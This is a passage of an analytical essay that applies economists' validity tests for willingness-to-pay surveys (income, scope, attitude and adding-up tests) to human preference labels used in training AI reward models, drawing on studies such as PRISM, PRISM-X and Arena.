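The t-value is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 counts as significant. Income mattered for the two useful goods but not for the island. The final model for Rottumeroog contained no economic variables, only attitudes, such as whether the government has a duty to protect the island. Wierstra and colleagues concluded that there are "serious doubts" about WTP for goods that people value without using.

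The result for the island doesn't look like a simple lack of data, because its 95 per cent confidence interval, about −0.27 to 0.06, excludes the estimates for both other goods. This assumes that coefficients from the slightly different models are comparable. All three groups also faced the same range of monthly costs, so the island wasn't just too cheap for income to matter.

The broader conclusion is much weaker because it rests on a single island, Rottumeroog. Schläpfer's review found that studies of goods people value without using them were not significantly less likely to show an income effect. Even for Rottumeroog, household size, which the researchers also counted as an economic variable, was borderline significant before they added the attitudes to the regression.

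### What a positive coefficient leaves open

The dikes had the clearest income effect of the three goods, but the amount people would pay barely changed with the size of the flood risk. Wierstra and colleagues gave different groups different risks. On average, people would pay 21.7 guilders a month to stop the chance of a flood rising from 1 in 1,200 years to 1 in 300, and 21.2 guilders to stop it rising to 1 in 100. Preventing the second, much larger increase should have been worth more. Respondents can evidently consider their finances without considering what they would be paying for.

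In the extreme case, a person might offer 0.1 per cent of their income to any good cause an interviewer mentions. A sample of such people would pass the income test, with an elasticity of exactly 1, but fail every scope test. People who think in round numbers could produce a similar pattern if the rich tend to say $100 where the poor say $20. Well-off respondents may also feel that an interviewer expects them to be generous.

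Education is another possible explanation. People with higher incomes tend to have spent longer in school, where they may have learned to care about endangered species. Researchers can control for education within a survey, but Jacobsen and Hanley couldn't do so across surveys because the studies had no common scale for it.

A more informative test is whether income matters more at higher costs. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that an extra dollar matters half as much to a household with twice the income. For illustration, let the log-odds of a yes vote be 1 + 500 × ln(1 − cost / income).

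| Cost | Yes votes, income $30,000 | Yes votes, income $90,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 73% | 73% | 0 points |
| $10 | 70% | 72% | 2 points |
| $60 | 50% | 66% | 16 points |
| $120 | 27% | 58% | 31 points |

The two kinds of household like the programme equally and vote differently only because the poorer one finds the money harder to spare. If richer people voted yes because of their education or a wish to look generous, we would expect a clear gap even at $10. The pattern in the table would rule out those explanations as the main cause, but it would not rule out a habit of giving a fixed share of income.

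### What a null result leaves open

The table also lists one innocent reason for failing the test, that the costs were too low for income to matter. Another is that the respondents had similar incomes. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.6, a survey has 200 respondents, and the logarithm of WTP has a standard deviation of 1 among people with the same income. If the logarithm of income has a standard deviation of 0.7, as it might in a national sample, the test will almost certainly detect the effect. If the standard deviation is 0.2, as it might be among junior staff at one employer, the test will detect it only about 40 per cent of the time.

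Poor income data cause similar trouble. Jacobsen and Hanley point out that surveys usually record income only as a range, and that respondents may leave out investments or a partner's earnings. Many published studies don't state whether income is before or after tax. Drupp and colleagues wrote to researchers to find out, and about 40 per cent replied. Carson and Czajkowski add that economists disagree about whether the relevant measure is current income, wealth or the money a household has left after its bills.

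Random errors in recorded income bias the estimated elasticity towards zero. If they account for a third of the variance in the logarithm of recorded income, a true elasticity of 0.6 will come out at about 0.4.

Schläpfer has suggested that the survey, rather than the income data, may be at fault. Respondents who are unsure what a good is worth may take the amount in the question as a hint, and if rich and poor people take the same hint, their responses will be too similar. Drupp and colleagues knew of no clear test of this idea, and recommend measuring income effects where people have real money at stake.

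### Choosing between two free answers

A rater who chooses between two AI answers gives up nothing by choosing the better one. The rater receives the same pay either way and has the same income afterwards. Adding income and costs to the Bradley–Terry model shows what this does to the test:

log-odds of choosing A = (r_A − r_B) + k × [ln(income − cost of A) − ln(income − cost of B)]

Here r_A and r_B are the values the rater places on the two answers, and k is the importance of money. When both answers are free, the logarithms are equal and cancel. This leaves the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, in which income does not appear. In effect, every preference label comes from the $0 row of the table above. Theory therefore predicts no particular sign for the coefficient on income, so a preference dataset can't pass or fail the test.

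Income may still be correlated with labels, because people with different incomes often want different things. Richer raters comparing two plans for a weekend away may prefer the one with the nicer hotel. They may also differ from other raters in education, age or politics. An auditor could run the regression on PluriHarms, which records each rater's income. If raters on high incomes gave harm ratings five points lower than everyone else, the auditor would learn something about those raters, but not whether their ratings were valid. Both groups could be reporting their views accurately, or both could be clicking carelessly in slightly different ways.

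The correlation could still matter to a developer. If income predicts labels and most raters are poorer than most users, the reward model will give too much weight to the tastes of poorer people. This is a sampling problem that would exist even if every label were accurate, and the developer can address it by recruiting different raters or reweighting the labels.

An AI rater has no income. Someone could prompt a model to answer as a person earning $30,000 a year and then as one earning $90,000, but a sensible difference between the answers would only show that the model can predict how income affects people.

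### Putting a price on the better answer

An income test is possible only if the rater gives up something by choosing an answer, and real consequences alone are not enough. In PRISM, participants who scored one model highest gave up further conversation with the others, but this was no smaller a sacrifice for a rich participant than for a poor one.

The most direct method is to charge money. A user types a question, sees short previews of two answers, and can have one free or pay 20 cents for the other. The user should need the answer, because a hired rater who will never use it has no reason to pay for a better one. The most basic prediction is that fewer people choose an option as its price rises. The auditor can also estimate willingness to pay in cents for, for example, the removal of one factual error, and check whether it increases with the number of errors removed.

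The income prediction also applies here, but at these prices the predicted effect is tiny. With k = 500, as in the table above, charging 20 cents for one of two equally good answers would lower its share of choices by less than a tenth of a percentage point for someone earning $30,000, and by even less for someone earning $90,000. No realistic sample could detect the difference. A better approach is to randomly give each user a budget of either $2 or $10 that can be spent only on answers. Users with $10 should buy the better answer more often. Because the budget is random, education and social status can't explain the result, so this is a cleaner test than any regression on household income.

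The experiment by Anthis and colleagues, in which people bid to use an AI tool, produced AI preference data with real prices. It isn't well suited to an income test because the tool's main value to participants was the chance of winning 50 cents, which has the same monetary value regardless of income.

### Waiting and reading

A test could also ask users to give up time. A chatbot could offer one answer immediately and a better one after a minute. Fewer users should choose the slower answer as the wait grows, and they should accept a longer wait for a larger improvement. Transport researchers have long used similar choices to study the value of travel time, as Carson and Czajkowski mention. But a rater paid by the hour loses nothing by waiting, so the test needs people who are using their own time.

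Income affects waiting differently from payment, because the longest wait a person will accept equals their WTP for the better answer divided by the value they place on a minute. Suppose WTP has an income elasticity of 0.6 and the value of a minute rises in proportion to income. Doubling someone's income then raises their WTP by 52 per cent but lowers the longest wait they will accept by 24 per cent. The exact figures depend on these assumptions. It is safer to predict that the acceptable wait should rise less with income than the acceptable price does, and may well fall. An auditor who found this pattern could be fairly confident that people were weighing the money or time they would give up, since greater enthusiasm among richer people would raise both.

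Ordinary labels don't account for the time it takes to read a long answer, because a careful rater has to read both answers before choosing. At 240 words a minute, a 480-word answer takes a minute longer to read than a 240-word one, but the rater spends that minute whichever answer they pick. This may be part of the reason that longer answers do so well in Arena. To make reading time count, the auditor could show a one-sentence summary of each answer with its length, and let users open only one. The share choosing the longer answer should then fall as its length rises, if the summaries stay the same and users don't take length as a sign of quality. The value of a minute implied by these choices should also roughly match the value implied by their choices about waiting.

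### A limited number of votes

An auditor can also create scarcity without money or delay by limiting votes. A rater might see 50 pairs of answers but vote on only ten, with a coin toss deciding the rest. Voting on one pair then means giving up a vote on another. Careful raters should vote on the pairs where the difference between the answers matters most to them, so pairs with badly damaged copies should get more votes than pairs with slightly damaged ones. If the auditor repeats the exercise with only five votes, the five pairs chosen should mostly be among the original ten.

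The auditor might also let raters cast several votes on one pair, to record how strongly they feel. If each vote costs one credit and has the same influence, a rater does best by putting every vote on the pair they care about most. Quadratic voting avoids this by charging n² credits for n votes. A rater who cares about three pairs in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 and has 56 credits should cast 6, 4 and 2 votes, which cost 36, 16 and 4 credits. With four times as many credits, the same rater should cast twice as many votes on each pair.

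Vote limits don't make the household income test possible, because every rater gets the same number of votes and can't exchange them for anything else. The auditor can instead vary the number of votes and check whether raters respond as people with a larger or smaller budget should. This also works for AI raters, provided the auditor gives the model all the pairs at once, since it can't ration votes between pairs it hasn't received.

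## Regressions on what raters say they value

An income test doesn't apply to preference labels because raters give up no money, but raters do have opinions about what makes an answer good. In a valuation survey, economists expect WTP to be higher among people who use the resource or care about it. An angler should usually be willing to pay more than a non-angler for a cleaner river, and a member of a conservation group should be willing to pay more than someone who thinks environmental rules have gone too far. Likewise, a rater who puts accuracy first should reward accurate answers more than other raters do.

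### Attitudes and willingness to pay

When respondents vote at a stated cost, researchers can add attitudes and use to the regression from the income test:

log-odds of voting yes = a − b × cost + d × concern + u × use + effects of controls

Concern might be a respondent's average agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements about the environment, while use is 1 for people who visit the place and 0 for everyone else. The survey passes if d and u are positive. Dividing either by b converts it to dollars. If b is 0.015 and d is 0.3, each extra point of concern adds $20 to WTP. The Rottumeroog survey passed this test but failed the income test.

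Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that dollar responses, like the punitive damages juries set, are better understood as expressions of attitudes than as economic preferences. On this view, someone who hears about oiled seabirds names a sum that conveys how upset they are. People who care more about the environment will name higher sums, as economists also predict, but the sums won't show what anyone would give up to save the birds. Kahneman and colleagues count the high correlation between dollar responses and other measures of attitude as support for their account. Both sides therefore expect d to be positive, so a positive d can't settle the argument.

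In experiments in the early 1990s, people read one-sentence descriptions of public problems. Some stated what they would contribute, while others rated how important each problem was. The problems ranked in almost the same order by average contribution as by average importance rating.

Critics replied that correlations between group averages are poor evidence about individual motives. Suppose each person's contribution and rating depend slightly on the problem and mostly on unrelated quirks, so that the correlation across individuals is only 0.1. Averaging over 100 people per problem cancels most of the quirks, and the correlation between the averages rises to about 0.92. Ryan and Spash (2010), in *Testing Kahneman's Attitudinal WTP Hypothesis*, avoided relying on averages by examining individuals. They found that some positive bids, but not all, were contributions to a cause rather than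 valuations. In a later version, *Is WTP an attitudinal measure?* (2011), they also argue that the clustering of bids on currency denominations counts against the attitudinal account. This argument seems weak, because someone who only wanted to express a feeling in dollars would also choose a round number.

The reply justifies some respondents' answers, but it doesn't justify the test, because a positive d can't distinguish people who value the good from people who are making a donation. How people respond to changes in cost and scope is better evidence of which they are doing.

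The objection matters less for preference labels. An economist needs to know what people would give up, while a developer mostly wants to know which answer raters think is better, so a label should express an attitude towards the answer. Labels are misleading when they express an attitude towards something else. For example, a rater who is enthusiastic about AI may call every quality important and give every answer a high score. Comparing raters would then show a correlation between priorities and scores that is unrelated to the content of the answers, so an auditor should compare answers scored by the same rater.

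### Letting feature weights vary between raters

The auditor starts with a regression of an answer's score on its features, then lets the weight on each feature depend on the rater's stated priority for the matching quality:

score = conversation average + sum over features of (β + γ × priority) × feature + effects of model and position + error

The conversation average absorbs everything the answers in a conversation share, including the prompt and the rater's generosity. β is the number of points a rater with an average priority adds for each unit of the feature. γ, the interaction coefficient, is the number of extra points a rater adds for each unit of the feature if their priority is one unit higher. If β is 2 and γ is 1 for factuality, a rater whose priority is one unit above average adds 3 points for each unit of factuality, and a rater one unit below average adds 1. The labels pass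 if γ is positive.

Relative priorities work better than raw importance ratings, because people say nearly everything is important. In PRISM, average importance was 90 out of 100 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality and 87 for fluency. The auditor can subtract each rater's average from their importance ratings and divide by their standard deviation. A rater who moves every slider to 100 then has no relative priorities and drops out of the regression. For a dataset of choices, the same equation works with the log-odds of choosing A over B on the left and the differences between A and B on the right.

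The auditor can shuffle the priorities among raters to learn how large an average interaction (γ) could arise by chance. Each rater keeps their own scores but receives somebody else's priorities, and the auditor recalculates the average γ. A thousand shuffles show the range of averages to expect when priorities aren't matched to the rater. Shuffling preserves whatever priorities the raters share, such as putting factuality above creativity, so labels can reflect the group's priorities even when the real average γ is no larger than the shuffled averages.

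### One set of scores and two results

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) ran this regression on PRISM, using 29,347 opening answers from conversations with 1,396 people. For each of seven qualities whose importance participants had rated beforehand, the researchers chose a text proxy, meaning a feature that a program can calculate. For safety, for example, they used the number of caution phrases.

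The average interaction across the seven qualities was 0.09 points on the 100-point scale, with a standard error of 0.08. About one in six random reassignments of the priorities gave an average at least that high. The confidence interval ends at 0.25 points, so a lack of data doesn't explain the failure. Only helpfulness showed much of a relation. Its interaction of 0.69 was significant by itself but not after correction for testing seven qualities. When the regression used raw importance ratings instead, the interaction remained significant after the correction.

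Chen and colleagues then replaced the text proxies with participants' perceptions. After each conversation, participants had judged their top-scored opening answer on the same seven qualities. The researchers averaged these judgments to build a profile for each of the 21 models, for example strong on creativity and weak on safety. They built the profiles from half of the participants and tested them on the other half, so that no one was tested on a profile that included their own judgments. They also removed the part of each judgment that the participant's priorities predicted.

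With these profiles, the average interaction was 0.93 (standard error 0.23). People who placed a high priority on a quality gave higher scores to models that others considered strong on it. When the researchers paired each priority with the profile for a different quality, the average fell to −0.06.

| Quality | Text proxy | Proxy's association with perceived quality | Interaction with proxy | Interaction with profile |
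|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects my values | Similarity to the rater's self-description | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Creativity | Variety of vocabulary | 0.01 | −0.24 | 0.31 |
| Fluency | Absence of cut-off or repetitive text | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1.43 |
| Factuality | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.01 | −0.30 | 0.71 |
| Multiple viewpoints | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
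| Safety | Caution phrases | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Helpfulness | Similarity to the prompt | 0.01 | 0.69 | 1.50 |
| Average | | | 0.09 | 0.85 |

The last column comes from a model that includes both the proxies and the profiles. Including both lowers the profile average from 0.93 to 0.85, and the proxies average 0.00.

The mismatched pairs matter because the seven profiles correlate at 0.92 on average. People mostly consider the same models creative, factual and helpful. If the result only meant that demanding raters like good models, pairing a priority for factuality with the profile for creativity should have worked nearly as well as the matched pair.

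Chen and colleagues also removed the part that the seven profiles share, and the average interaction fell to 0.29. This drop of two thirds may be mostly a change of units. Because the profiles correlate at 0.92, what is left of each varies only about a quarter as much as the original. If the researchers measured this remainder in its own standard deviations, as they did the text features, an unchanged effect would be about 0.24.

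### Why the proxies failed

The third column of the table suggests why the same scores failed one test and passed the other. Five of the seven text proxies had almost no association with the quality that participants perceived. An answer full of dates and names can be wrong, and an answer can be safe without containing the word "caution". A poor proxy shrinks the estimated interaction. If the true interaction were 0.93 and a proxy had a correlation of only 0.1 with the perceived quality, the estimate would be about 0.09.

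This can't be the whole explanation. The proxies for fluency and multiple viewpoints matched perceptions best, but their interactions were 0.13 and 0.10, no better than chance. However, even these two matches were weak, and the standard errors are above 0.2, so the table doesn't refute the explanation. As a middle course, the researchers also combined all 12 of their text features, using the weights that best predicted perceived quality. The combined measure had an average interaction of 0.42 alone and 0.33 alongside the other measures. This fits the idea that measures closer to perception do better, although the differences from the other two measures could be due to chance.

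Profiles also average many people's judgments, which removes noise. But a profile describes a model as a whole, so it gives the model's best and worst answers the same value for factuality. The researchers checked the result by resampling participants, but it rests on only 21 models from 2023, and another set might give a different result.

An auditor who had run only the first test could have blamed the raters for scoring carelessly or not knowing what they wanted. The second test makes both explanations less likely, since careless scores wouldn't correlate with only the right qualities. It suggests that the problem is in the analyst's measures. Before running this kind of test, the auditor should ask some raters how factual or helpful they find the answers and check that each proxy predicts what they say.

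The effect that passes the test is also small. For a rater whose priority for a quality is one standard deviation above average, the interaction adds less than two points to the difference in scores between a model one standard deviation above the average profile and a model one standard deviation below it. By comparison, the highest and lowest scores in a typical conversation were 52 points apart.

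### What people ask for in their own words

PRISM participants also wrote a few sentences of feedback after each conversation. Chen and colleagues used text-matching rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers. The rules flagged at least one request for a shorter answer from 7 per cent of participants and at least one for a longer answer from 24 per cent. When an independent coder checked a sample, about three quarters of the flagged requests were real, but the rules had missed roughly four out of five of the actual requests.

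Even with this crude measure, participants' requests predicted how they scored answers. On average, an answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation received 5.56 more points. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. Based on the fitted line, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length roughly no weight. The relation held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. The seven relative priorities added no detectable information about the weight on length.

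This is good evidence that people know something about their own taste, at least for a feature as plain as length. "Too long" is also much easier to check against a text than "creative and inspiring".

Requests in a conversation had no detectable relation to the weight on length in that same conversation, where one would expect the relation to be strongest. Selection may partly explain this, because a rater who gives a long answer the top score for being the best of the four continues with that model and is then more likely to complain about length.

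Participants also moved sliders to record why they had chosen their favourite answer. These reasons were associated with the qualities they perceived (a standardised association of 0.55) but barely with the text proxies (0.03). For example, people who found an answer creative tended to say they chose it for its creativity. But they made both judgments together after the conversation, and may have reported one impression twice. The attitude objection applies fully here, because answers to two questions that measure the same feeling will agree whether or not that feeling influenced the choice.

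### From patterns in a group to predictions about a person

Raters can differ in stable ways even if nobody can measure any one of them well. Chen and colleagues estimated that the lasting weight people put on length had a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9 per cent of people would prefer the shorter answer, other things equal. But PRISM has a median of only six conversations per person. When they split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.02. Simulations showed that with so few conversations, real differences of this size would produce a correlation almost that low.

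Personal information therefore did little to help predict scores in conversations the model had not seen. A model that treated everyone alike put 65.8 per cent of pairs in the right order.

| Change to the model | Percentage points of accuracy gained |
|---|---|
| Add stated priorities and text features | −0.23 |
| Add stated priorities and profiles | 0.02 |
| Add requests in other conversations | 0.13 |
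| Add the person's past liking for each model | 0.13 |
| Add demographics and AI experience | −0.55 |
| Use a better model of the average rater | 1.11 |

The best gain from knowing the person is 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in every 770. The highest upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence intervals is 0.30 points. These small gains don't contradict the profile result, because a regression on 1,396 people can detect an effect that is far too small to help predict one person's choices. They do mean that a developer shouldn't expect a seven-slider questionnaire to personalise a chatbot.

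*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation by bringing back 530 PRISM participants after two years for blind conversations with four versions of a chatbot. One was an ordinary model, one was further trained on everybody's PRISM labels (the pooled version), one had the same training plus a learned code for each individual, and one was given a written description of the participant. Participants chose first answers from the individually trained version 31.8 per cent of the time, from the pooled version 28.5 per cent, from the ordinary model 22.0 per cent and from the version with the description 17.7 per cent.

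The labels from 2023 evidently recorded something lasting, since training on them produced models that the same people preferred in 2025. Most of the benefit came from what the participants had in common. After full conversations, they scored the individually trained version only 1.46 points out of 100 above the pooled one. In hypothetical bids, they offered about 10 cents a week more for it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

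Participants also thought their self-descriptions were stable. When shown what they had written in 2023 about the AI they wanted, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is a lenient test, because it is easy to agree with one's own words. The poor result for the written descriptions is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems, because half of the descriptions contained only demographics and the model that used them gave the shortest answers. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, participants no longer chose that model significantly less often than the ordinary one.

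The study also has a version of the test for AI raters. OpenAI's GPT-4o received a participant's demographics, values and wishes for AI, along with the participant's four conversations. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Some of that accuracy must come from knowing what people generally like. Giving GPT-4o another participant's profile would show how much comes from the participant's own profile.

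Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about stated tastes. They surveyed 60 readers about their reading habits and what they look for in a text, then had each reader choose one passage from each of 100 pairs of short literary passages. Models trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the remaining ten with 75.8 per cent accuracy. The best model that used the survey reached only 63 per cent for readers outside its training data.

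The real gap is probably much smaller, because the researchers tested each personal model on its ten held-out pairs after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. A model that guessed at random each round would score about 74 per cent this way. The real models' predictions must have overlapped a lot from round to round, which limits how much this selection inflated their scores, but a simpler personal model tested without it scored only about 62 per cent.

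We also can't attribute the whole 63 per cent to the survey, because that model learned what readers like in general too. An AI model with no information about any reader predicted the majority's choice about two thirds of the time. Chung and colleagues suggest that their questions may have missed what drives choices, that 60 readers may be too few, or that stated tastes may contradict actual ones. Only the last would be a failure of self-knowledge. Shuffling the survey responses between readers would be a useful check here too.

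An auditor can avoid self-reports by comparing groups that should differ, as economists compare users of a resource with non-users. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) sorted readers by which textual features best predicted their judgments of creative writing. Most general readers fell into one group and most critics and other experts into the other, although the sorting did not use their backgrounds. But the general readers and the experts came from different datasets, so the groups may partly reflect differences in the texts they read.

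### Features that should not matter

All of these tests look for a relation that should exist, while the reverse test looks for one that shouldn't. WTP for a cleaner river shouldn't depend on which trained interviewer conducts the interview, and a label shouldn't depend on which side of the screen an answer appears on. If it does, something is wrong with the data, whatever the raters say they value.

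Length, formatting and refusal language are less clear-cut, but PRISM's survey didn't ask about any of them, and they had large effects. In the regression by Chen and colleagues, these are the points that go with an increase of one standard deviation in each feature, among answers to the same prompt and after allowing for the model:

- length: 5.56
- similarity to the prompt: 3.69
- lists and headings: 1.93
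- absence of cut-off or repetitive text: 1.58
- caution phrases: 0.05
- refusals and disclaimers, such as "as an AI": −2.14

Length predicted scores even though PRISM had kept answers short. It also predicted them in later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, but its coefficient fell to 1.84. The five features outside the survey explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the seven text proxies.

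Chen and colleagues had to choose their features in advance, and raters may respond to something no researcher has thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues find features automatically in *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026). They compute an embedding, or list of numbers, for each answer and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then expresses the difference in terms of 32 features, of which only about four are active for a given pair. An AI model looks at the pairs where a feature is strongest and describes the feature, for example as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if it also fits pairs the model hasn't seen. Finally, they run a logistic regression of the labels on each feature, controlling for length.

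In PRISM, answers that declined to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic won 14 percentage points less often, and answers that asserted a definite opinion won 8 points less often. Participants seem to have wanted a balanced discussion, a preference that counting refusal phrases would have missed. On Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) presents a related method that compresses labels into written principles, which can also expose biases.

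Movva and colleagues checked their features against reasons raters wrote in another dataset, Community Alignment. An AI judge matched 60 per cent of the reasons to at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33 per cent for inactive features picked at random. Raters' accounts of their choices therefore carry information, but the 33 per cent rate also shows how easily a vague reason matches a feature.

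An automatic description can also mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the examples suggest that they objected because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A regression on their stated attitudes to the environment might have produced a false alarm. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability in all answers, including those to people who ask about it.

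The method also finds features on which raters disagree. Most raters in Community Alignment preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. Adjusting for this one preference improved predictions more as the number of conversations per rater rose to 16. The tiny gains in PRISM may therefore be partly due to its raters' short conversation histories.

### When a length effect is an error

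A positive coefficient on length doesn't show that raters made a mistake. When answers are only about 50 words long, a longer one may contain more information. PRISM participants perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, though they could have been mistaking length for content.

The weight on length was also 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones, and it rose with the length of the prompt. We would expect this if people wanted more detail on complicated matters, whereas a blind habit of choosing the longest answer should be about equally strong everywhere. The requests for shorter answers also suggest that length scores reflected what people wanted, because those who asked for shorter answers scored accordingly.

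An auditor can test this with three versions of an answer. The first is short, the second adds empty sentences to the first, and the third is as long as the second but adds relevant facts instead. Raters who want information should choose the third over the second and shouldn't choose the second over the first. If the padded version beats the short one 65 per cent of the time and the informative version does no better than the padded one, the raters are rewarding length itself. The auditor could then point out the padding and ask again. Raters who change their minds had made a mistake, while those who don't may prefer a chattier style.

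Other features can reflect real preferences and still be bad for a reward model to learn. In PRISM-X, an AI judge rated answers for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, on a ten-point scale. Among answers of the same length, participants' scores were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy. On Arena, many of the refusals that voters rejected were responses to harmful requests, and the winning answer often supplied what the user had asked for. No validity test would flag those votes, because they reflect what the voters wanted.

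## Adding-up, cycles and agreement between question formats

An auditor has to survey raters to compare labels with their stated values, but can run consistency tests without a survey because these compare people's responses with one another. The most demanding consistency test economists use is the adding-up test, which checks whether the value of a whole programme equals the sum of the values of its parts.

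Suppose people would pay $30 to protect a beach and $42 to protect both the beach and the marsh behind it. These answers pass a scope test, but so would an offer of $31 for both. The adding-up test predicts an exact amount. Once people have paid the $30 and the beach is protected, they should be willing to pay another $12 to protect the marsh.

### Valuing the parts in sequence

Let v be a person's well-being, which depends on whether the beach is protected (1 or 0), whether the marsh is protected, and income y. W₁ is WTP for the beach, W₂ is WTP for the marsh once the person has the beach and has paid W₁, and W₁₂ is WTP for both together. By the definition of WTP:

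v(0, 0, y) = v(1, 0, y − W₁)

v(1, 0, y − W₁) = v(1, 1, y − W₁ − W₂)

v(0, 0, y) = v(1, 1, y − W₁₂)

The first two lines show that a person who pays W₁ + W₂ and gets both places is exactly as well off as at the start. The third shows the same for a person who pays W₁₂. If more money is always better, W₁₂ must equal W₁ + W₂.

A researcher can't test this by asking one group about the beach, another about the marsh, and adding the results, because the second group values the marsh as the only protected place. If either place would satisfy most of their wish for a walk by the water, they might pay $20 for the marsh. The separate values would then add up to $50, even though a perfectly consistent person would pay only $42 for both.

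Having already paid for one programme also lowers what people would pay for another, by an amount that depends on the budget they have in mind. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of the available money, and a household would pay $30 for either of two unrelated programmes alone. With $30,000 available, it would pay three cents less than $60 for both. If it thinks of only $100 as available for such things, it would pay $51 for both.

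The economist Peter Diamond described a proper adding-up test in 1996. For a good with two parts, it needs three samples. One values the first part and another values the whole. Researchers tell the third that the government has already committed to the first part, at a stated cost to the household, and then ask them to value the second. With four parts, the test needs five samples. Bishop and Boyle (2021), in *On Adding-Up as a Validity Criterion for Stated-Preference Studies*, warn that the test requires stronger assumptions about preferences than a scope test, demands more of respondents, and may compromise consequentiality. People who have to imagine that a fictional programme already exists, and that they have paid for it, may well stop believing that the survey will influence anything.

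### The Oklahoma river and lake survey

In *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) ran the test on a bundle of water-quality improvements. They adapted a survey by Chapman and colleagues, which they had earlier criticised, about a river system and lake in Oklahoma. Separate online samples valued the whole programme and each of four increments. The values of the increments added up to $610, about three times the $201 for the whole programme. They concluded that either the survey had not elicited truthful answers or people's true preferences were inconsistent with standard economic theory.

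For comparison, people who would pay the same amount for any environmental improvement would produce a ratio of four.

In a working paper commenting on the study, Whitehead (2017) objected that the survey had not described the earlier increments as provided and paid for. If so, the parts should add up to more than the whole, and the result isn't a failure. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2020) answered in *Reply to Whitehead* that respondents did learn that the earlier increments were already in place, and that simulations showed that having paid for them had a negligible effect. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Whitehead says he asked for the questionnaire twice and never received it.

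Desvousges and colleagues also pointed out that respondents who ignore scope completely would pass Whitehead's alternative test, which allows the parts to add up to any amount above the whole.

Whitehead also objected to the data. Each sample covered six costs from $10 to $405, with an average of only 33 people per cost. Support for the whole programme rose from 61 per cent at $45 to 69 per cent at $80, and all five samples had at least one case where support rose with cost. With so few people, the difference between two neighbouring costs has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so these rises could easily be noise. But when votes are noisy, the WTP estimate depends heavily on the estimation method.

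| Method | Whole | Sum of four parts | Ratio | Whitehead's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assumed distribution, reversals smoothed out | $201 | $610 | 3.0 | Fail |
| Linear model, negative WTP allowed | about $250 | about $420 | 1.7 | Pass |
| Linear model, negative WTP ruled out | about $440 | about $1,120 | 2.6 | Fail |
| Logarithmic model, medians | $201 | $359 | 1.8 | Pass |

The parts add up to much more than the whole in every row. The two tests that passed did so only because the difference was not statistically significant.

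Desvousges and colleagues replied with a list of 12 alleged mistakes. They were right that the sum of medians isn't the median of the sum, which matters a lot when a few people have a very high WTP. They simulated the correct figure from Whitehead's own model and got $4,904, about 24 times the median for the whole. They also thought it implausible that many people would have a negative WTP for cleaner water. The model that allows negative WTP gives a negative average for one increment because fewer than half of that sample would pay even the lowest cost.

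Whitehead conceded one mistake in *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024). In a further check, he had estimated $445 for the whole and $1,079 for the parts, with standard errors of $174 and $193. He had counted this as a pass because the 95 per cent confidence intervals, about $104 to $786 and $701 to $1,457, overlap. But two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant. Here the difference of $634 has a standard error of $260, so it is significant at 2.44 standard errors from zero.

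Whitehead then argued that those symmetric intervals misrepresented the uncertainty in WTP, which is asymmetric. WTP in this model is calculated by dividing by the effect of cost, so the result can be very large when that effect is poorly measured. A simulation that allows for this gave an interval of $234 to $2,062 for the whole, which includes his new estimate of $1,114 for the parts. He took this as support for his original conclusion.

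It supports his complaint about the data better than it supports the survey method. Four times the estimate for the whole is about $1,750, which is also inside the interval, so a sample that ignored scope completely would have passed too. The test result depended on the choice of estimator because there were too few votes to constrain the estimate. An auditor planning a similar test should choose the estimator beforehand and check that the sample is large enough to detect a failure.

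Both sides had worked for parties to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Whitehead says BP funded the 2015 study, and he consulted for the State of Florida on its damage claim.

### Adding up along a chain of answers

An adding-up test on labels is simpler because raters pay nothing. The auditor takes a flawed answer C, corrects a date to make answer B, and then adds a missing step to B to make answer A. Comparing B with C gives the value of the first improvement, and comparing A with B gives the value of the second once the first is in place. Raters can see the first improvement on the screen, whereas respondents in a contingent valuation survey have to imagine that an earlier programme already exists.

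In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B equal A's score minus B's score. The log-odds of A over C should therefore equal the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time, the log-odds are ln(0.70 / 0.30), or 0.85. If B also beats C 70 per cent of the time, the log-odds of A over C should be about 1.69, which is a win rate of 84.5 per cent.

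Suppose A beats C only 72 per cent of the time. A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so there is no cycle, but no three scores can reproduce these win rates. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward model predicts about 65, 65 and 77 per cent, which is wrong for all three pairs.

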